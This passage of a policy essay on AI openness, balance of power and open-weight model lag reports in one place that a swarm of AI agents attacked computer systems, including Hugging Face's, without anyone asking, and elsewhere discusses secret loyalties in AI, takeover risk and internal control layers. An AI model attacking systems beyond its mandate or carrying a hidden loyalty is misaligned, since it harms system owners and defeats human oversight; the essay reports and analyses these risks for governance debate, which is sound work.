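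Publishing an AI's goals without its abilities may be difficult in practice. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) proposed releasing the code that defines an AI's goals while withholding the code that makes it good at achieving them. The public could then check whether the goals were acceptable without being able to build the system. This would suit an AI whose goals are in a separate piece of code. But in today's models, much of what governs behaviour is spread through the weights along with the abilities, so a developer can publish its intentions but has no separate goal code to release.

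### Closing later

Bostrom also considered a compromise in which a developer publishes freely at first and stops when advanced AI is near. Early publication does little harm, since the information would probably have spread by then anyway. But a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes hasn't credibly promised to share advanced AI, and the hope that it would was a main reason for wanting openness.

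OpenAI's leaders had already discussed this compromise in private. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever replied the same day. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from court documents.

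Sutskever read the essay as a warning about a "hard takeoff", a sudden, runaway growth in AI's abilities. If that happened, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" build unsafe AI. He didn't dispute this, and wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. The "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

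The email shows that within weeks of announcing OpenAI, two of its founders accepted the haste objection for the last stage of development. They also saw early openness partly as a way to hire people, one of the incentives Bostrom describes. Their plan did not answer the secrecy objection, because OpenAI would eventually have become a closed developer with access to others' published work.

OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange in its dispute with Musk to show that he knew the mission did not require open-sourcing the most advanced AI. The exchange is weaker evidence that the company became closed for safety reasons. In the same post, OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for compute, and that later that year it decided with Musk to create a for-profit company. A company that has to earn a return on that much money has reason to keep its methods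 private whether or not it fears a hard takeoff.

### Alexander's revision

The cost of compute also undermined part of the early case against openness. In his Slate Star Codex essay, Alexander suggested that researchers might need only a few basic principles to build an AI about as clever as a cow. They might then reach human intelligence by setting the number of simulated neurons in a line of code, and superintelligence by "adding another zero". If so, publishing the principles would be like sending everyone the plans for the Model T bomb.

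But adding a zero takes roughly ten times the hardware. The parable works only if nearly everyone can build the bomb, although Alexander did give Dr. Amoral a supercomputer and Sutskever's email did specify overwhelming hardware. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2016) answered Alexander's essay within three months by pointing to the scale of computing that the first human-level AI would require. Even the people building AI underestimated how much computing they would need. OpenAI's founders at first planned to raise $100 million in total.

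In August 2026 Alexander wrote on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he was neutral on open weights. He said that he and others had objected to OpenAI's original plan before they knew about "compute, training, or scaling". They had pictured AI as algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone with an open model become a frontier laboratory. He finds that scarier than the present situation, in which people who have a model "can use it but not improve upon it".

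Alexander also sees some protection in the closed companies' persistent lead, which worries people who make the secrecy objection. If these companies learn to make their own AI safe while open models remain dangerous, they will have about six months to warn everyone and prepare. He adds that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so the six months would help only if the companies solve that problem first.

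His revision is right about most people who download a model, but "not improve upon it" isn't true of everyone. Fine-tuning can improve a model at particular tasks, and a company or state with large data centres can do far more, especially if it has the training methods as well as the weights. The need for compute limits the possible Dr. Amorals to a few well-funded organisations, rather than anyone with a computer. But it does little to restrain those organisations, which are also best placed to profit from a published method while keeping their own improvements secret.

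## The case for a balance kept by other means

People who think releasing the strongest models is dangerous may still not want one company or state to end up in charge. Several proposals are meant to keep power divided while the weights of the most capable models stay private. Depending on the proposal, developers would share their safety research, end the secrecy around their best models, agree not to merge, or slow down somewhat.

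### Sharing only the safety research

The essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* turns Bostrom's approval of openness about safety techniques into a policy for governments. It predicts that states will take over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at all intellectual work. It recommends that states keep their capability research private but publish their alignment methods, which are meant to make an AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

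Suppose the United States finds a better way to detect when a model is being deceptive. If it publishes the method instead of classifying it, its rivals can replace their less safe methods and become less likely to lose control of an AI, while the United States still has the stronger models. The essay describes this as giving up "one second of lead time" to move the doomsday clock back ten minutes.

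Safety-only sharing would not stop a developer from pulling ahead. The argument for it depends on the leader keeping its lead, since that is why a government might agree to publish. Such sharing therefore addresses the objection about haste much better than worries about domination.

The claim that publishing "costs nothing strategically" is also too strong. The essay concedes that some methods improve both safety and capability, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. For such methods, it suggests redacting the details that add capability, or accepting a small loss where that is impossible.

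A less direct drawback is that a reliable alignment method would also let rivals make fuller use of their strongest models, which developers have to restrict when they can't trust them. Some of those rivals may be dictatorships. The essay warns that AI could replace the enforcers whose loyalties and moral limits have restrained authoritarian governments, and a method that makes AI reliably obedient would make that replacement easier.

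Outsiders can test a published method, but they have to trust that the developer uses it and has held nothing important back. The essay proposes an independent authority to decide what counts as an alignment improvement, and international inspections like those for nuclear material. According to the essay, state agencies will not volunteer, and democratic institutions would have to compel them. That approach would not cover states without such institutions. Countries with no frontier project would get the safety methods free but no share of the capability.

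### Publishing what the strongest models can do

A developer can also keep its weights private without hiding what its models can do. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, guesses that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects companies to keep AGI secret for longer while they use it to automate their own research.

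A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks even a power-hungry company would tell the White House about the project, because a president who is involved will see a whistleblower as a traitor. If the AI turned out to be trustworthy, this small group could use it to take over the government.

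He wants companies to commit to publishing their best internal test results once their models pass an agreed level. They would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. Each company would maintain a public "safety case" explaining why it believes it is not endangering people, and would let employees criticise the document without clearance.

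Kokotajlo used to accept the objection that openness makes developers rush. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and he expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing even if the American public does not. He cites the Manhattan Project, which stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He says he is not confident in this view, and it conflicts with the formal model that Bostrom cited, in which developers take more risks when they know how close their rivals are.

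Disclosure gives rivals, legislators and the public a chance to act before a lead becomes decisive, so it restrains a leader only if one of them is able and willing to act in time. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that power will belong to whoever chooses the AI's goals, and that if a company made such a disclosure, the US government would choose them instead. Kokotajlo had already granted that the same few people would make the decisions, but he hoped that more people would inform those decisions and that an outright seizure of power would become less likely.

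The public would also have to trust a company to list its best model. Ten thousand outside researchers could catch some false claims about the models they were given, but they could not examine a model they had never heard of. The company could also end their access, which it could not do if they held the weights. Their access would create more opportunities for distillation, which the monitoring would have to catch.

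### Several closed projects instead of one

Disclosure is more useful if people outside the company can interpret it, and many of the people with the expertise to do so work for its competitors. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, gives this as one reason to keep several projects going instead of merging all Western AGI development into a single project, which would probably have close ties to the US government.

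A single project would have no Western competitor with similar systems and no commercial pressure to sell its best systems, so it could more easily keep them for itself. It could also more easily give its AI a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, because fewer independent experts could expose it. Outsiders do better with several projects, because companies that compete for customers sell better products sooner and for less. But as customers, outsiders gain little ability to build the next model themselves.

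A government could try to get the same benefits from a single project by licensing many companies to adapt and sell the project's models, and by limiting how the project may use its money and influence. Forethought considers such rules less robust than real competition because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse.

The main argument for merging is that Western companies would stop racing one another. Pooling their compute might also lengthen the American lead over China, giving the project time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Forethought doubts that a merger would reliably bring these benefits. China might merge its own projects in response, a large project might be bureaucratic, and a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause. One project would have fewer systems to protect from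 theft, but spies would have more reason to attack it.

Forethought calls the overall effect of merging projects "very unclear", though its best guess is that merging would be harmful because it would concentrate power. That guess assumes that governments can regulate the worst effects of racing between companies. If they can't, keeping several projects preserves the close race that Bostrom feared. One project could also outgrow the others, and Forethought accepts that power might become concentrated without a merger.

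### Agreeing to go slower

None of these arrangements limits how fast a developer may work. In September, Amodei (2026) called for such a limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

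By pacing, he means that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argues that now even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

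- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from outside the kind of continuing access that an employee has. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compares this to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this is legally difficult, so they would need government support.
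- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators, which do not slow anyone down. A limit on speed would restrain the leading developer, but it depends on companies and governments that had not agreed to it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, doubts that Amodei's measures address the risk he describes, and repeats Anthropic's remark that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is".

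The evaluators would make a company's promise to slow down more credible, provided that rivals trust them and the company shows them everything. Inspection between hostile states is harder, because an inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating may also learn secrets worth stealing.

Countries outside the democratic group would have to live with standards they did not help set. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* made this objection to an earlier plan by Amodei. It argues that if the risks are as large as he believes, governance "cannot stop at the boundary of a single democratic coalition". It proposes a United Nations process on verification, with the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks playing a central role in setting standards. A body with wider legitimacy would have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary,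 restrict them.

### The White House Accord

About two weeks after Amodei's essay, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The document has one page of text and one of signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories committed to four layers of control over frontier models:

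1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the companies should also make sure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
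4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as deliberately light-touch and reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

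The first layer applies during training, so it covers the unreleased models that worry Kokotajlo. But the auditors' reports go to the company's own board, so outsiders have to trust the auditor, the directors and the company that appoints them. The four layers don't require a company to tell the public or its rivals what its strongest model can do, share safety research or give outside scientists access. They also set no limit on speed, so a signatory could comply fully and still leave the others far behind. Developers that did not sign, including Moonshot AI and every other Chinese company, have no obligations under the accord and no say in the standards.

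The companies have at least set themselves a deadline of 31 December 2026 to hire their outside auditors, and deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

### Do these arrangements protect incumbents?

Supporters of open release can reply that all of this leaves the present leaders in place. Konwinski's complaint about a "permissioned frontier" applies to outside researchers whose access a company can withdraw, and to customers who can choose among several closed suppliers but cannot build a competing model. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, or bending rules to suit the firms they should restrain. He also promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead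 in AI", which gives companies and countries trying to catch up a reason to object.

Whether a speed limit protects the leader depends on who has to obey it. Suppose a follower is twelve months behind and improves as fast as the leader. If an agreement halves everyone's speed, the follower will take twenty-four months to reach the leader's present level, so its lag doubles. If the agreement halves only the leader's speed, the follower will catch up completely in twenty-four months. A limit that applied only at the frontier would help followers. Amodei doesn't specify in his outline which kind he wants.

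Common standards raise a similar problem. Google can easily afford an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee, but a start-up may not be able to. If Congress made the accord's measures compulsory, newcomers might have to meet standards that six incumbents had written among themselves. Congress could avoid much of this problem by exempting companies whose models are well short of the frontier.

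Forethought asks what would stop a single project from "ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power", and the same question applies to a company that has signed a voluntary accord. People can keep using a downloaded model even if its developer breaks its promises, but the model becomes outdated. A promise to accept inspection could cover each new model.

Companies can support both approaches, as Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI did by signing both the accord and the July statement in favour of open weights. Open models could still undermine an agreement to go slower. If a developer outside the agreement published weights as capable as anything its members were allowed to build, the members would gain little safety by waiting. They would have to drop the limit, persuade that developer to join, or ask governments to restrict its models.

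## How far open models trail the frontier and who can build on them

An outsider could more easily undermine an agreement to slow down if open models are close behind the frontier. At the start of December 2026, the best open model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model, and the best American open model was about six months behind. Other estimates from the past two years range from two to ten months, mostly because researchers measure different things.

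### How researchers measure the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) derives the three- and six-month figures from an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, it finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December the leading open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

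This kind of lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot had announced K3.1 Pro and put it in its own apps by late October (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Counting from the announcement on 24 October, the lag was 53 days. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, also planned to hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks in August while it strengthened the safety controls (Axios, 2026, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). The launch date is better for comparing what developers can build, and the date the weights are released is better for comparing what everyone else can obtain.

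Raschka's figure measures how long ago closed models passed the level of today's open ones. Open models may need longer than that to reach today's closed ones. Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model on 3 December, scored 368, which is 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. Closed models took 84 days to cover the 14 points between Ergo's score and Kimi's. At that pace, open models would need about six months to gain 31 points. This estimate is rough because the pace isn't steady, but it shows that a three-month lag can understate the gap in ability.

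The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models were four months behind closed ones on average between January and late May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. These estimates allow for measurement error in Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the scores and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch replaced this lenient rule with one that required the open model to have the higher score outright, the 2026 average rose to six months for the same models and tests.

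Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, instead compared models by the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete with a 50% success rate. On this measure, open models trail the frontier by about 4.4 months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

### Hacking and unfamiliar tests

The lag also varies by skill, and governments have paid most attention to hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as closed models four months older.

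AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. In one 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has far fewer networks than short tasks, and the networks had no active defenders. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the gap was broadly unchanged in December, when K3.1 Pro did as well on three new networks as a closed model from June.

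Estimates for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases that figure on an October comparison of GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch's index of cybersecurity tests. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), likened the model's ability to build complete attacks to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months before. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in drawing attention to the dangers of Z.ai's models, but as a seller of closed models it gains little by making its own lead look short.

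A model can be close to the best overall but far behind in one skill. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure, but *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2% on a joint British and American test of hacking ability, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than it did overall. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, by US government testers, rated it similar overall to a closed model six months older and similar at hacking to one four months older.

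Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, which Epoch gives as one reason its own estimate may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post covering 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. The secret tests are probably a better guide to how an open model will handle unfamiliar work.

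### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons use closed models that outsiders could test. Epoch warns that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, and Raschka warns that they may have reached a given score earlier in private. For example, Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend important software.

If Kokotajlo is right that the public learns about frontier capabilities three to nine months late, a model three months behind the best public one may be six to twelve months behind the frontier.

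The correction should be smaller when comparing developers, because Moonshot and Z.ai also have models they haven't released yet. It applies in full to anyone who has to wait until a model is released for download.

### What keeps the lag short

The leading closed companies do not publish the weights of their best models, so open developers have to keep up in other ways. According to Commey (2026) in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a group can get a substitute for a restricted model by developing one independently, obtaining the weights through theft or a leak, distilling the model, buying access through an intermediary, or waiting for a rival or foreign developer to release something as good.

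Commey's model treats these routes as independent, each with a constant rate of success. The group uses whichever succeeds first, so the rates add. If the rates are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the average wait is 1/(λ₁ + λ₂ + …).

Suppose followers have three routes to catching up, which would take 12, 12 and 24 months on average if each were the only one. Their rates are 1, 1 and 0.5 per year, which add up to 2.5, so the average wait is 0.4 years, or 4.8 months. Blocking one of the 12-month routes lowers the total rate to 1.5 and raises the average wait to eight months. The real routes overlap, since a developer with a strong model will also get more out of distillation, but the example shows why no single measure is likely to stop followers from catching up.

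Published research gives everyone a shared set of methods, and staff who change jobs take unpublished methods with them. In 2023, researchers left Meta's AI laboratory, FAIR, for the new French company Mistral in what SemiAnalysis calls the "Mistral exodus". Mistral released an open-weight model that September.

Followers can also put more effort into methods that are already known to work. *Kimi K3*, from the open-model newsletter Interconnects, attributes the model of that name largely to Moonshot scaling up its data, algorithms and training environments. With DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, DeepSeek switched very quickly to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and released one sooner than many American companies did.

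The compute needed to match a given frontier model also falls quickly. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August, has a similar score on Epoch's index, but Epoch estimates that its training took about eleven times as many operations. Epoch labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Moonshot reached a similar score within six months using much less compute. This is the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe.

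Closed companies also catch up with one another quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no later model has led for much more than three months. The short lag between open models and the frontier is therefore weak evidence that open release keeps developers level. Several large companies would probably stay close together even if all of them kept their weights private, although far fewer people would then have a recent model of their own.

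### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It transfers more when those answers include the reasoning steps, because the new model can then learn problem-solving methods that the original developer found through long and expensive experiments. The new model doesn't get the original's weights or training data. Distillation also requires access to the original model's answers, so it can't help a follower catch up with a system that its developer uses only in-house.

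The dispute is partly about how much of Chinese developers' progress distillation explains. Amodei thinks it can bring them close to the frontier. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues for a simpler explanation of that model's results: "Z.ai is very good at what they do". The researchers behind the model have been building the same line since 2021.

The developers' own accounts don't settle whether their gains came from distillation. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training teaches a model to carry out tasks after it has learned from a very large collection of text and other data. At this stage, developers can distill another company's model or use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes without copying anyone's answers. Moonshot attributes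 the gains in K3.1 Pro to much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, but a company that had relied on distillation would have little reason to announce it.

The dispute is also about what governments should forbid. Amodei's category of "industrial-scale distillation" and the July coalition's category of "unlawful extraction" are both hard to define technically, because a start-up that trains on a few thousand answers it has paid for uses the same procedure as a company that collects millions through false accounts. A workable rule would have to be based on scale, deception or breach of contract.

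Enforcement would lengthen the lag if Amodei is right about how much distillation matters, but would have much less effect if Interconnects is right. Closed companies could also protect themselves by offering their strongest models to fewer customers. Open models might then seem closer to the released models while falling further behind the frontier.

### Running Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. This saves computation but not much memory, because different pieces of text need different parameters and the machines have to keep all of them ready.

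If each parameter takes up one byte, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes. Holding them takes at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a common size in data centres, and the text that the model is working on needs more memory still. Storing each parameter less precisely, in half a byte, would halve the number of chips but might make the answers worse.

This puts K3 out of reach of most individuals but well within reach of a large company or a government. Anyone else can pay a cloud company to run it. That makes them depend on a supplier again, but they can choose among several that offer the same model. They can also wait for a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year.

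### Building the next model

Someone who has K3's weights can build on the model as well as run it. Moonshot made an improved model, K3.1 Pro, from the same base about three months after K3, and Z.ai took two months to improve GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, also without training a new base.

A rival with enough chips could in principle have started from the same published weights. But it would have lacked much of what Moonshot and Z.ai had, including their training tasks, their code and staff who had already done the work. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included all the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

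A new base model also takes far more compute. The operation counts in this table come from Epoch. The last column assumes each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, can achieve in practice.

| Model | Release | Score on Epoch's index | Operations used in training | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
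| Kimi K2.5 (open weights) | January 2026 | 148 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | about 1,900 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 150 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | about 21,000 |
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 147 | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | about 160,000 |

The minimum of 35 chips needed to hold K3 would take about 13 years to repeat the training of K2.5, an older and weaker model. With 2,000 chips, which many firms and most rich countries could afford, it would take under three months. But they would end up with a model at the level of January 2026, and they would also have to pay for data, staff and the experiments before the final training run. Konwinski's estimate of billions of dollars for a new frontier model includes those costs as well.

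Customers give the leading companies another advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, and that revenue from AI pays for further investment. A developer that publishes its weights loses some of that feedback and revenue when other companies run the model for their own customers. It can still learn from people who use its own apps, as Moonshot presumably does.

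### Who supplies the open models

Thousands of people publish open models, but few of them could train something like K3. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) traced 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day, and excluded downloads of models more than a year old because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody is really using.

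Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads before late 2022, but their share then fell sharply. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%. Unaffiliated individuals had 33.8%, and international or online groups had 23.8%.

Power may be less evenly distributed than this suggests, because many of the individuals and groups adapt models that somebody else trained. The account with the most downloads, at 16.4%, belonged to the online community around LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers. Such communities largely repackage other developers' work. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries that compress or fine-tune the main models. When the researchers credited downloads to the original developers, they saw signs that DeepSeek and Alibaba's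 Qwen might be starting a new period of concentration.

Download counts are also a crude measure of influence, because a student trying out a model and a cloud company preparing to serve it to a million customers each count once. The data include image generators and other specialised models, and they end almost a year before Kimi K3 came out.

The share of downloads going to models whose developers disclosed their training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. More people were therefore using models they could run and modify but not rebuild.

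American companies have turned to open models mainly to save money. The chief executive of the software company Kong told Axios in July 2026 that use of open weights had surged in the previous quarter because flagship closed models were "too expensive". Mozilla's chief technology officer said cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that one investor expected open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' queries.

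Many of the strongest open models come from China. A company that adopts one keeps its copy but relies on Moonshot, Z.ai or a few similar developers for the next model, and they may have reasons to stop publishing. These developers also decide what the published version can do. Maier notes that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights, and it could have kept the more capable version for itself. American policy is another source of uncertainty. According to Mozilla, the American government debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it.

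For most users, then, open weights have replaced one kind of dependence with a milder one. Developers who can train a new base model are closer to parity, since several are within months of one another. Whether that gap is small enough depends on how fast AI is improving. American customers who want to avoid Chinese suppliers can use Ergo instead, which puts them about three months further behind on Raschka's figures.

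## How fast AI improves itself and what a short lead is worth

How much a three-month lag matters depends on how fast AI improves. This is why the critic in the 2010 LessWrong exchange listed runaway self-improvement first among the obstacles to a balance and gave only a 0.4 probability that it would never happen. There was little to measure then, but AI now does a growing share of the work of building AI, and researchers have begun to estimate how much this speeds up progress.

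### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The slang word "foom" comes from a debate in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who founded LessWrong the following year. They disagreed about whether one AI project could start small and outgrow the rest of the world.

Both thought that AI could bring extremely fast growth. Hanson extrapolated from the shifts from hunting to farming and then to industry, and suggested that the world economy might come to double every week or two. But he expected many firms and countries to share in this growth. In his view, progress comes mostly from many small innovations made in many places, which spread as people copy them, sell them and take them to new jobs. A project that traded improvements with others would therefore tend to beat one that tried to invent everything itself.

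Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself would break this pattern. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next one, so its growth could turn explosive, as a nuclear chain reaction does once each fission triggers slightly more than one other. He also doubted that AIs with different designs could easily exchange what they had learned, so a project's improvements would mostly stay within that project.

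Hanson has turned out to be more accurate about how easily improvements can spread. Most developers now train similar kinds of model, so a published technique often works for several of them, and a complete set of weights can be copied perfectly. But Yudkowsky's argument about speed doesn't depend on incompatible designs, because copying takes time and the leader keeps improving while others copy.

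### What a fixed lag is worth

Suppose a follower reaches each level of capability exactly *L* months after the leader. If capability doubles every *d* months, it doubles *L*/*d* times during the lag, so the leader is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower.

| Lag | Leader's advantage if capability doubles every 3.6 months | Leader's advantage if it doubles every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
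| 7 months | 3.8 times | 15 times |

A follower stays within a factor of two of the leader only if its lag is shorter than the doubling time, so when progress speeds up, followers have to copy faster to keep the same relative position.

The figure of 3.6 months comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in the hours the task takes a human. Mozilla used the same measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole record and about 131 days since 2023. At a doubling time of 196 days, a three-month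 lag would have given the leader a time horizon only 1.4 times the follower's.

Self-improvement could make each doubling of AI capability take less time than the last. Suppose capability, *A*, grows at a proportional rate of *cA*^*a*, where *c* is a constant. Doublings get faster if the exponent *a* is positive, which happens when each gain speeds up research by more than it makes the next gain harder to find. If the two effects cancel out, *a* is zero and capability doubles at regular intervals. If the second effect is larger, *a* is negative and each doubling takes longer.

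With *a* = 1, the solution is hyperbolic growth, *A* = 1/(*c*(*T* − *t*)), where *t* is the present date and *T* is the date at which the formula becomes infinite. A follower *L* months behind has the capability that the leader had at *t* − *L*, so the leader is ahead by a factor of (*T* − *t* + *L*)/(*T* − *t*). Even if the lag stays at three months, this factor grows from 1.25 at a year before *T* to 2 at three months before and 4 at one month before.

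Real growth can't become infinite, so it would have to leave this curve before *T*. Until then, under the formula, openness could matter more in a runaway than in ordinary times. If publication shortened the lag from three months to one, the leader's advantage would fall from 4 to 2 a month before *T*, but only from 1.25 to 1.08 a year before. Even with the shorter lag, the leader would be further ahead a month before *T* (2) than it was a year before *T* with the three-month lag (1.25).

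These calculations are illustrations, and task length doesn't measure power. A company whose AI can finish tasks twice as long doesn't have twice the ability to dominate a market or win a war. Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

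The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long humans take to do the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that raises both developers' horizons by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between them.

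### One path through a takeoff

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, sets out a more detailed path. His takeoff period starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems, and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A capability index *F* goes from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and grows at a rate of

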